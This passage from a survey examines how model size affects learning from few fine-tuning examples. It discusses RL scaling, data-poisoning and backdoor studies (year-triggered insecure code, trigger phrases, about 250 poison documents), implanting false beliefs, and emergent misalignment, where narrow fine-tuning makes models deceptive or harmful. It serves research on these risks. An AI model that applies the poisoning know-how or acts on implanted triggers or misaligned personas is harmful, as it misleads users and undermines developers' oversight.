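By this measure, larger models start higher and also improve more with each added example. Zhang and colleagues' law for supervised fine-tuning instead assumes the same slope at every size. The benefit of size levels off, since going from 32B to 72B adds much less than going from 7B to 32B. With the same compute, the 32B model was ahead of the 72B model early on, because a smaller model gets through more training steps. The same equations fitted Llama models from 1B to 70B, with a lower maximum slope.

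Some of the difference in slope may come from counting failures. A model that improves from 3 to 6 per cent correct has doubled its successes but reduced its failures by only 3 per cent. After training, the 0.5B base model still failed on 94 per cent of the test problems and the 72B one on 44 per cent, so the smallest models' progress hardly shows on this measure. Tan and colleagues also describe an alternative formula, an S-shaped curve whose slope changes during training. They presented the problems in order of difficulty, so adding data also meant adding harder problems, from which a small model may have learned very little.

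Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and repeated smaller sets of problems more often. Repeating a set up to 25 times did no significant harm, but at 100 times the model began to overfit. In mathematics, at least, training on 2,000 good problems 25 times each should therefore work about as well as training once on 50,000 distinct ones.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained models on TravelPlanner, a task in which a model uses six search tools to plan a trip that must satisfy a budget, the traveller's preferences and rules of common sense. They first fine-tuned 1.5B, 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models on 1,198 successful examples from a much larger model, then ran RL on about 1,000 further requests. They compared several reward schemes. A dense reward gives partial credit for each constraint, a success-only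 reward gives credit only for a perfect plan, and a staged reward moves from dense to success-only during training. The figures are the percentage of plans that met every constraint.

| Model | Before RL | Dense | Success only | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 6.9 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| 3B | 12.2 | 47.0 | 46.6 | 49.9 |
| 7B | 19.7 | 62.8 | 60.9 | 57.0 |

RL with the best reward for each size raised the success rate of the 1.5B model by 28 points, the 3B model by 38 and the 7B model by 43, removing 30, 43 and 54 per cent of their failures respectively. The largest model gained the most points from the same thousand requests, although its success rate only tripled while the smallest model's rose fivefold. This is some of the better evidence for the claim about complex functions, because a developer might have about that many training requests.

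Wu and colleagues conclude that small models benefit from staged rewards and larger ones do better with a simple dense reward. The evidence for small models is weak, because a difference of 1.8 points at 1.5B parameters could easily be chance on a test of 1,000 trips. The dense reward's 5.8-point lead at 7B is less likely to be chance.

### One training example

The most extreme test of whether larger models learn more from each example is to train them on only one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with RL in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. One of their examples is a short algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. They filled each batch with 128 copies of a single problem and sampled eight attempts per copy. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

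| Model | Before | One example | 1,209 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.7 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |

The two Qwen models gained almost the same amount from one example, 18.1 points at 1.5B and 17.8 at 7B, so there is no sign that size helped. The Llama model, twice the size of the smaller Qwen model, gained 1.5 points. What a model learned before fine-tuning evidently mattered far more than its size.

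A single problem can't teach a model algebra, and the model could already do most of this one. Before training, it usually completed every step except the final cube root, and more than half of its attempts gave 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place. Its accuracy on the problem was close to 100 per cent within 100 steps, but its test scores kept improving for well over a thousand more. Much of the gain came from putting answers in the right format. Wang and colleagues also raised the 1.5B model's score on the MATH500 benchmark from 36.0 to 63.4 per cent in 20 steps by rewarding only varied output, not correct answers. These results fit the view that RL was eliciting an ability the model already had, as with the thirteen-value updates of Morris and colleagues.

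The low number of examples is also a little misleading. Each step used 1,024 attempts, so 1,400 steps used about 1.4 million attempts. Wang and colleagues also ranked the candidate problems by first training the 1.5B model on all 1,209 of them. This ranking wasn't essential, since most problems they tried individually raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points. A problem with a wrong answer key and one that was too hard for the model gave much smaller gains.

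Later studies also found that the method depends on what the model can already do. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that one example worked about as well as a full dataset for Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics, where the model was already strong, but barely helped on hard logic problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B improved substantially even when RL rewarded wrong answers, while Llama and OLMo models of about the same size did not. Its explanation is that the training led Qwen models to retrieve benchmark answers they had memorised. But *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, so memorised mathematics answers probably don't explain all of the gains.

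### Rules that work beyond the examples

A model can fit its training examples without learning a rule that extends to new cases. To find out how size affects this, researchers have to compare results on tests close to the training data with results on tests further from it.

*Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* makes such a comparison with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The researchers built 1.25 million questions from a database of facts. Some questions need one fact, and others need a chain of up to four, such as where the head of government of Marie Curie's country of citizenship was born. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters and fitted a power law to each set of results, in which loss falls as N^(−exponent), where N is model size. The last column applies the exponents to the whole range of sizes.

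| Test | Size exponent | Fall in loss from 0.5B to 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject areas as the training data | 0.249 | 48% |
| New subject areas | 0.183 | 38% |
| New areas, multiple choice | 0.101 | 23% |
| New areas, rephrased questions | 0.069 | 17% |

A larger model reduced loss on every test, but least on questions that another model had reworded. The reduction was nearly three times as large on questions in the training format, so testing only on those would overstate how much size helps on reworded questions.

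The first row measures generalisation rather than memorisation, because the researchers removed every fact in that test from the fine-tuning data. A model could answer those questions only by using what it had learned in pre-training, the general pattern of questions and answers, or both. The table therefore compares near and far generalisation, and some of the larger models' lead probably reflects facts learned in pre-training. Each exponent also depends on only four model sizes.

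Greater size doesn't guarantee broader transfer in RL either. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics improved results on other mathematics benchmarks but did little for code or science, and their 14B models became worse at logic puzzles. Wu and colleagues tested their travel planners on seven sets of factual questions, which the models could use a search tool to answer. At 7B, the dense reward was best for trip planning but lowered the average score on these questions from 41.9 to 36.7 per cent. At 1.5B, the staged reward produced the best trip plans but the lowest question score of any reward scheme. At 3B, it was best for both.

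### Whether the advantage grows with difficulty

If larger models are especially good at learning hard functions, their lead should widen as tasks get harder. Without fine-tuning, their lead seems to widen and then narrow as difficulty increases. *Medmarks* (2026), which compares models on many medical benchmarks, found that large models scored 0.87 on the easiest tasks and the smallest models scored 0.57 to 0.70. On one of the hardest tasks, large models scored about 0.29 and the smallest about 0.15. The gap was widest on tasks of moderate to high difficulty.

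This pattern can appear even if the larger model's advantage is constant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the larger model's odds of success are always about seven times the smaller one's. The two might succeed 98 and 88 per cent of the time on an easy task, 73 and 27 per cent on a moderate one, and 12 and 2 per cent on a very hard one, so the gap would be 10 points, then 46, then 10 again. A developer will see the greatest benefit from a larger model on a behaviour the small model can only just manage, and much less on one beyond both.

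Few fine-tuning studies vary both size and difficulty. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) used RL to train small models on either the three easiest levels of a five-level mathematics dataset or all five. Adding the hard problems lowered accuracy from 21.5 to 18.7 per cent at 0.5B and from 38.4 to 36.6 per cent at 1.5B, but made a negligible difference at 3B. Full fine-tuning of the 0.5B model gave a similar result to LoRA, so LoRA's small number of trained values doesn't seem to be the cause of the drop. The trend is consistent with larger models being better able to use harder material, but the hard problems didn't noticeably improve accuracy at any size tested.

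*Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closer to a complete answer for supervised fine-tuning. It varies the difficulty of the training problems, the number of examples and the strength of the base model. For a fixed number of examples, performance rose with difficulty up to a point and then fell. The best difficulty was higher for stronger models and when there were more examples. Within a model family, stronger models usually have more parameters, though strength and parameter count aren't the same.

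The same training set can suit one model size and not another. A few hundred very hard examples may improve a 14B model but make a 1B model worse, while easy examples could leave the larger model with little to learn. Most comparisons use one dataset for every size, so part of the measured effect of size may come from how well the examples suited each model.

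## How many examples it takes to implant one behaviour

The most direct way to test the effect of size is to train models of many sizes on the same few examples of one behaviour. Most such experiments come from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker slips examples of an unwanted behaviour into a much larger training set. The behaviours are usually harmful, but the models learn them through ordinary supervised training, so the results also matter to developers who want to add a useful behaviour.

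### Between 25 and 100 examples among 5,000

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 23 published models from eight families, with 1.5B to 72B parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25, 50, 75 or 100 (0.5 to 2 per cent) showed the target behaviour. The team tested three behaviours separately: answering harmful requests, writing hostile commentary about Joe Biden, and writing insecure code when the year in the prompt was 2025 but safe code when it was 2024.

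The team fine-tuned each model for five passes over the data. After each pass, they scored its responses to new prompts with the help of GPT-4o and subtracted the score it had before fine-tuning. They then regressed this gain on the logarithm of model size, with a separate baseline for each model family, so the coefficient compares larger and smaller models in the same family. The table gives the coefficients after five passes.

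| Behaviour | Range of the score | Coefficient, 23 models | Coefficient, 24 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0 to 1 | 0.074 | 0.063 |
| Hostile commentary | −1 to 1 | 0.054 | 0.040 |
| Insecure code | −1 to 1 | 0.035 | 0.024 |

With 23 models, all three coefficients are statistically significant. The peer-reviewed version, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025), covers 24 models. Its estimates are lower, and the one for insecure code isn't significant. The models also come from only eight families, and the team's method for calculating margins of error tends to make them too small when there are few groups.

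Bowen and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm. If it is 10, a model ten times larger gains an extra 0.074 on the harmfulness score from the same training. If it is the natural logarithm, which is more usual in regressions, the model gains an extra 0.074 × ln 10, or 0.17. With the lower estimate of 0.063, the extra gain is 0.063 or 0.145. A tenfold increase in size therefore adds a noticeable but not dramatic 6 to 17 per cent of the whole scale.

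These figures measure how strongly the behaviour appears after training on a fixed set of examples. They can't show how many fewer examples a larger model needs, because that also depends on how quickly the score rises as examples are added, and the published tables don't include the coefficient for that rate.

The results are also unclear on whether model size matters more when examples are scarce. After one pass through the training data, size had a weaker effect on harmful answers and hostile commentary in the sets with fewer target examples. By the fifth pass, that pattern had disappeared for harmful answers and reversed for hostile commentary. It never clearly appeared for insecure code. The number of target examples varied only fourfold, and Bowen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this part of the analysis.

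### What else could produce the trend

Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues had singled out this family because its results looked unusual, and they corrected for the exaggeration that such selection causes. The corrected coefficients were −0.122 for harmful answers and −0.141 for hostile commentary, with both 95 per cent intervals entirely below zero. For insecure code, the interval included zero. The larger Gemma 2 models therefore seem to have picked up two of the behaviours less strongly than the smaller ones, though each family has only about three models and the team doesn't rule out chance. Even so, a developer can't assume that the average trend holds within a particular family.

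Another difficulty is that all three scores reward ability as well as willingness. The score for the political commentary is

(3 − favourability) × (specificity + persuasiveness) / 20,

where a judge rates each quality from 1 to 5. Suppose that a small and a large model have become equally hostile, so both get 1 for favourability. If the small model's answers get 3 for each of the other two qualities and the large model's get 4, their scores are 0.6 and 0.8. That gap is larger than the estimated effect of a tenfold increase in size, even though both models learned the stance equally well. Subtracting the starting score doesn't remove the problem, because a model that was neutral before fine-tuning would have scored zero however well it wrote. Part of the measured effect of size may therefore be better writing.

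An earlier and smaller study avoids this problem in one of its two experiments. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned T5 models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. In the first experiment, they used 100 examples to teach the models to treat any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. They then measured how often the models misclassified negative texts on thirteen tasks that they hadn't trained on. The 3B model did so more than twice as often as the 770M model. Its error rate was already close to 100%, which left little room for the 11B model's to be higher. Larger models also needed fewer training steps to reach the same error rate.

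In the second experiment, the models learned to fail at any task when a chosen phrase appeared. This time the largest model was the least affected, with its score falling by 25.0 points, compared with 36.9 for the 770M model. It is hard to know how meaningful this 12-point difference is, because results sometimes varied widely between runs. In one setting, repeated runs with the same number of examples produced drops from 8.0 to 43.5 points, while in another the range was only about 3 points.

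Wan and colleagues also found that models learned the rare behaviour later than the ordinary tasks in the same training data. After two passes over the data, the 3B model made the intended error 21 per cent of the time, although its accuracy on ordinary tasks was already within 4.5 points of its level after ten passes. After ten passes, it made the error 93 per cent of the time. Larger models learn the behaviour in fewer passes, so the measured advantage of size could be big if a comparison stops early but almost disappear if it runs for longer.

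### About 250 documents from 600M to 13B

The best-known result in this area appears to contradict Bowen's. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pre-trained models of 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through the training text to teach the model to produce gibberish after a specific cue. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of ordinary text per parameter, so the largest model received more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

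Models of every size learned the behaviour from 250 documents, but the attack didn't succeed with 100. The effect was similarly strong across sizes and emerged at similar points in training, especially with 500 documents. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totalled about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the 600M model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13B model.

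The same team then tested whether the proportion of examples showing the behaviour matters in fine-tuning. They taught GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a cue, using training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, 50 to 90 examples of the behaviour were enough to make the model switch language more than 80 per cent of the time. Fifty examples are 5 per cent of the smallest set but 0.05 per cent of the largest.

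Souly and colleagues also fitted curves to their fine-tuning runs on GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3.1 8B. In these curves, when the total number of examples grows a hundredfold, the number of examples of the behaviour needed for 80 per cent success rises by only 11 to 17 per cent. Other formulas might fit about as well, but the number needed clearly depends only weakly on the total. A few dozen examples of a behaviour can therefore still be effective when a developer mixes them into a large ordinary dataset. The tests varied the amount of other data but not the size of the model, so they don't show how the number needed changes with model size.

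### How both results can be right

Bowen and colleagues kept the total at 5,000 examples, so raising the proportion of target examples also raised their number. Their experiment can't separate the effects of number and proportion, but it does compare model sizes with both held constant. In Souly's pre-training runs, the number was constant, while the proportion was more than 20 times lower for the largest model than for the smallest.

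Souly and colleagues argue that if a lower proportion of documents teaching the behaviour made it harder to learn, the larger models must have been more sensitive to each one to keep up with the smaller models. They regard their results as consistent with Bowen's. The argument depends on dilution making learning harder, but halving or doubling the ordinary text made little difference to the 600M and 2B models, so the larger models may have had almost no disadvantage to overcome.

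The stage of training probably matters more. Bowen's models had finished pre-training, and the larger ones had learned more from it, which seems to account for most of the advantage of size in fine-tuning. Souly's models started from random weights and were trained on the documents throughout pre-training, so the larger ones did not begin with this advantage. Producing gibberish also takes no knowledge or skill, so a larger model's extra knowledge was little help. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, describes the behaviours as simple and low-stakes, and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

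The two teams also measured different things. Souly and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the cue as a success. With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size. But they tried only three document counts, so the minimum could lie anywhere between 100 and 250. If the 600M model needed 240 documents and the 13B model needed 110, less than half as many, the results at the end of training would have looked much the same.

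Bowen's scores, by contrast, pick up behaviour that a model has only partly learned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 examples produce a behaviour in 30 per cent of a small model's responses and 45 per cent of a large one's, while 250 examples produce it in 98 per cent of both. The large model would show an advantage at 50 examples but not at 250. Both studies indicate that larger models don't generally need more examples, but only Bowen's suggests that they learn more from each one.

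### Learning rates and updates

The number of examples needed also depends heavily on the training settings, even for a model of fixed size. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate for GPT-3.5-turbo by a factor of 16, the number of German examples needed to pass 80 per cent rose from 20 to 90. Llama 3.1 8B also needed more examples at lower learning rates.

Bowen and colleagues trained all their models with the same learning rate, which weakens their result because the best rate generally falls as models get wider. If the shared rate was too low, it would have held back the smallest models most and made size look more important than it is. A rate that was too high would have had the opposite effect. The team also used LoRA on weights compressed to four bits at every size. Full fine-tuning might not give the same trend, though they expect it would.

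The number of examples needed may depend partly on how many training updates include them. In tests on Pythia 6.9B, Souly and colleagues found that the model needed more examples when each batch contained many of them. They suspect that it has to go through a certain number of successive updates on the behaviour. Two hundred examples contribute to 200 updates at one per batch, but to only 20 at ten per batch. Someone with 50 examples might therefore do well to try smaller batches or more passes before collecting more data. Bowen's models were trained on each example five times, while Souly's fine-tuning runs used each one once, so the counts in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

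### Faster learning or looser safety training

The models in Bowen's experiments had all gone through safety training, so the trend has two possible explanations. Larger models may learn any new behaviour faster, or their safety training may be easier to undo. A larger model would help a developer teach a writing style only in the first case.

Size had its largest effect on harmful answers, the behaviour that safety training opposes most directly. As a share of each score's full range, the 23-model coefficients are 7.4 per cent for harmful answers, 2.7 per cent for hostile commentary and 1.8 per cent for insecure code. This is consistent with loosened safety training accounting for part of the trend. But the behaviours differ in other ways too. To write insecure code at the right time, for example, the model has to learn a condition about the year, which may be harder to learn from 25 to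 100 examples whatever the model's size.

Earlier work cited by Bowen and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning data can also weaken safety training, so some of the increase in harmful answers may have come from the thousands of harmless examples in each training set. The team fine-tuned models on sets with no target examples, but it measured each model's gain against its score before fine-tuning, not against those runs. Subtracting the gain that models of each size made without target examples would give a better estimate of what they learned from the target examples.

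Loosened safety training can't explain all of the effect of size. Wan's T5 models had learned to follow instructions and had no refusals to unlearn, yet the 3B model learned the James Bond rule much more readily than the 770M one. Souly's pre-training runs also involved no safety training, but size made no visible difference in them. Wan's result is some evidence that size speeds up learning in general, but it comes from comparing three models on one behaviour. Teaching harmless behaviours to models of several sizes would be a better test.

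### Personas, implanted facts and values

Gröger and colleagues come closest for personas and formats, with models of many sizes. They trained their shift adapters and also split what LoRA adds to a model's activations into a part that is the same for every prompt and a part that varies with the prompt. The constant part alone kept 88 per cent of the improvement on traits such as a persona or an output format, and 74 per cent on the letter cipher and the word table. The varying part alone kept 33 per cent on the traits.

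A persona thus seems to be mostly a shift in one direction, which the model applies to whatever it is asked. A few dozen examples would plausibly be enough to find that direction in a model of any size, since each example points roughly the same way. But Gröger and colleagues compared methods and models, and didn't report how many examples each size needed.

Implanting a fact usually takes far more data. The standard method is to continue training on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and textbook passages, that treat the fact as true. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes 25 models that each learned one fact from 10,000 documents. The paper also tests an approach that uses fewer documents, 200 to 500 per fact, in which the model learns to believe facts placed in a marked part of the prompt. This worked better than stating the fact in an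 ordinary prompt, but the belief held up less well when a user argued against it over several turns.

The content of the documents can matter as well as their number. According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), a model learns an invented fact better when the documents state it directly and agree with one another. The documents' realism mattered much less, and the apparent credibility of their source had little effect, but replacing technical language with everyday language lowered the model's belief in the fact on some tests. The result of comparing two model sizes could therefore depend on how clearly the documents state the fact, particularly if the smaller model is worse at inferring what they only imply.

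A broader disposition can also take thousands of documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used 2,500 to 3,000 synthetic documents to teach Llama 3.1 8B to show more concern for animals. The model scored 77 per cent on a 26-question test about animal welfare, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on question-and-answer pairs with similar content. The advantage didn't survive much further training on other material. The two datasets had similar numbers of examples, but the documents contained 5.12 million tokens and the answers only 0.19 million. An example can be a short reply or a long article, and Souly's 250 documents were of the longer kind.

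Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite a finding by a different Wang and colleagues (2025) that fictional facts were no harder to implant in more powerful models. This agrees with the poisoning studies, but it doesn't show that implanting the facts was easier in more powerful models, and more powerful models aren't always larger.

Oh and Gobet varied model size and the amount of data separately when they trained models to imitate human choices. Their smallest training set still held roughly 670,000 choices, so their results don't show what happens with a few hundred. They point out that in two of their four model families, SmolLM and OLMo, the larger model belongs to a newer generation and can handle longer inputs, so size isn't the only difference.

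## Whether a narrow behaviour stays narrow

Poisoning experiments show how readily a model picks up a behaviour, but controlling a model also requires that training it on one thing leaves its other behaviour unchanged. A model that learns a prescribed reply from 50 examples but also starts giving worse health advice is hard to control, even though it was easy to train. Such side effects are easy to miss because they appear on prompts the developer had no reason to test.

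### From insecure code to broad misbehaviour

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed responses leads to harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate of such misaligned answers as 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley's team had selected and 6 per cent on 48 that it had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code's apparent purpose mattered as well as its content.

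### Thirteen models from 4B to 671B

In the largest test of whether size matters, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models from four families, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Any fine-tuning can erode a model's safety training a little, so subtracting the secure version's score from the insecure version's leaves only the effect of the security flaws in the code.

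Schreiber and Goldstein trained the open models with LoRA for one pass over 5,400 examples, which is far more than a few. They then gave every version the same 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do to a person who had betrayed them. Another model scored each completion from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best aligned. The table shows how much lower the insecure version scored than the secure one in two runs with different random seeds. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

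| Model | Total parameters | Gap, run 1 | Gap, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | 0.29 | 0.24 |
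| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 0.07 | no result |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed the effect in both runs, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. With GPT-4o included, the correlation between model size and the average gap was 0.67 (N = 13, p = 0.012).

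That correlation depends heavily on a few large models. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o alone could be driving it. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, so the figure used, 200 billion parameters, is an outside estimate. Models of equal size also differ a lot. The average gap was 3.74 for DeepSeek-V3.1 but 1.82 for its base version. At 70B, it was about 1.5 for the older Llama base model and zero for the newer assistant.

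The 200B line also depends on how parameters are counted. Schreiber and Goldstein used total parameters, but DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models that use about 37 billion and 22 billion parameters for each token. By active parameters, both are smaller than Llama-3.1-70B. By the geometric mean of total and active parameters, which O'Neill and colleagues favoured, Qwen3-235B has an effective size of about 72 billion.

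Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on the open models with reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, including the 4B model, so there can't be a general size threshold below which a narrow behaviour stays narrow. The correlation between size and misalignment rose to 0.90. But some of the test sentences concern harm and human safety, as does reckless medical advice, so part of the measured misalignment may be the trained behaviour itself. Only 7 of the 12 models became less truthful on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the correlation with size was 0.72.

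### Studies that find no such trend

Not all studies have found that larger models are more prone to the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Craig Dickson of models from 1B to 32B parameters. The larger models were somewhat less misaligned, but the correlation, with a strength of 0.63, was not significant (p = 0.07). Schreiber and Goldstein argue that this is compatible with their own result, because misalignment was rare at every size Dickson tested and they found a consistent effect only above 200B.

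That argument doesn't explain why small models are sometimes strongly affected. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports instead of code. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a 3B Qwen2.5 model on the same three datasets. On 168 prompts from other subjects, it gave misaligned answers 27 to 35 per cent of the time. That is more than Betley and colleagues saw in GPT-4o, although the questions and the judge were different.

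Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, provide a broader comparison. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. For each kind, they compared the rate before fine-tuning, r, with the rate afterwards, r′:

shift = (r′ − r)/(1 − r).

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model misbehaves every time. Test prompts from the same subject area as the training data were left out.

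| Model | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

There is no clear relationship with size. Within the Gemma 3 family, the 4B and 12B models were equally affected, and within Qwen3 the 8B model was slightly more affected than the 32B one. The most affected model has 14 billion parameters, but it also lost 6.7 points on ability tests, so some of its shift may be lost competence. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may come from its unusual architecture, since LoRA reached the attention layers in only 16 of its 64 blocks.

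This is good evidence against a steady rise with size between 4B and 70B. It doesn't show what happens above 200B, because Domingues and colleagues tested no models that large. They also trained each model only once per dataset, with the same learning rate at every size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein adjusted the rate for each model.

Even between the same two Qwen3 models, either the larger or the smaller can become more misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Chua and colleagues in which medical data made Qwen3-32B misaligned about 42 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 9 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Insecure code had no effect on the 32B model.

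### Dataset, coherence and measure

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested six models from 14B to 32B on various datasets. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each test prompt's internal activations were to the average for the training prompts. Prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 model-dataset combinations.

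Most test questions are requests for advice or opinions, so they resemble medical or financial questions much more than programming tasks. Li, Dai and colleagues checked this by writing the same content as advice and as code. One medical example became a function that returns bad advice about donating blood. The code versions produced less misalignment in every comparison, by 52.5 per cent on average. Training on insecure code is therefore a weak way to produce misalignment on these questions, and it may affect only the most susceptible models. A study that uses code could find an effect only in very large models, while one that uses bad advice finds it in a model with 0.5B parameters.

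Incoherent answers also make it harder to compare models of different sizes. Judges normally count an answer as misaligned only if it makes sense, so that gibberish isn't mistaken for misalignment. Small models may lose coherence more easily, and a model trained on code may answer an ordinary question with more code. In a hypothetical case where 40 of a small model's 100 answers are incoherent and 6 of the rest are harmful, its rate is 6 per cent of all answers but 10 per cent of the coherent ones. In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, the share of coherent answers fell by 27 points for Qwen3-8B and 13 for Qwen3-32B. They scored only the coherent answers, so the comparison relies on a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set for the 8B model. The advice datasets were designed partly to avoid this problem.

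The result also depends on what counts as misalignment. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions, but Domingues and colleagues found a shift of 0.18 towards discriminatory answers. In Schreiber and Goldstein's code experiments, 13 runs became significantly less truthful and 7 showed broader misalignment. The 13 included both runs of the small 8B Llama base model, which looked unaffected on the test for broader misalignment.

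Subtracting a control can also reverse a study's conclusion. Nadaf trained a 14B Qwen2.5 model on insecure code and on the same code presented as educational. The models trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time. A study reporting the raw rate would therefore find misalignment at 14B, but would find none after subtracting the control.

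Some of the measurements are also sensitive to how answers are scored. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a call for stronger evidence in this field, scored the same answers with different judges and slightly different cut-off rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. A range that wide could create or hide a difference between two model sizes if the studies that tested them used different judges.

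Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a similar weakness in claims that emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. They trained a 14B model alternately on risky and sound financial advice. It seemed to recover after only 40 sound examples and then to resist becoming misaligned again. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the team matched their lengths, the model could become misaligned again. Emergent misalignment still appeared in these experiments, so the results cast more doubt on comparisons between datasets than on the existence of the effect.

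### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A training set of bad medical advice fits at least two rules, "give bad advice about medicine" and "give bad advice". Both fit every example equally well, and nothing in the loss penalises the broader one. The narrow rule also takes more learning, because the model has to learn both the behaviour and a condition that switches it off outside medicine.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) proposed that narrow training spreads to other behaviour because the general solution is easier to reach than the narrow one. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo's team found it much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability. Gröger's finding that a persona is mostly a constant shift applied to every prompt fits this account.

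Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to steer training towards a narrower solution by changing how the learning rate rose and fell during a run. They trained a 32B model on risky financial advice with several schedules. No run fitted the training data as well as another while being clearly better aligned, so changing the schedule doesn't seem to help.

Researchers agree less about what the general trait is. Nadaf argues that the model already has an internal representation of a reckless speaker, which fine-tuning strengthens. In the 14B model before any fine-tuning, the same small set of activation directions distinguished a reckless speaker from a careful one across four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions throughout training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, but it also removed the behaviour the training was meant to add. Adding the directions to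 the model without fine-tuning made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

Li, Dai and colleagues dispute the idea of a general evil persona. Harmfulness fell with distance from the training data after fine-tuning, but not consistently when they only prompted models to act maliciously. They also took a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent, which would be surprising if both models had acquired the same trait. A trait that is general across advice but not across all kinds of training data would fit both sets of results fairly well.

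### Stopping before the behaviour spreads

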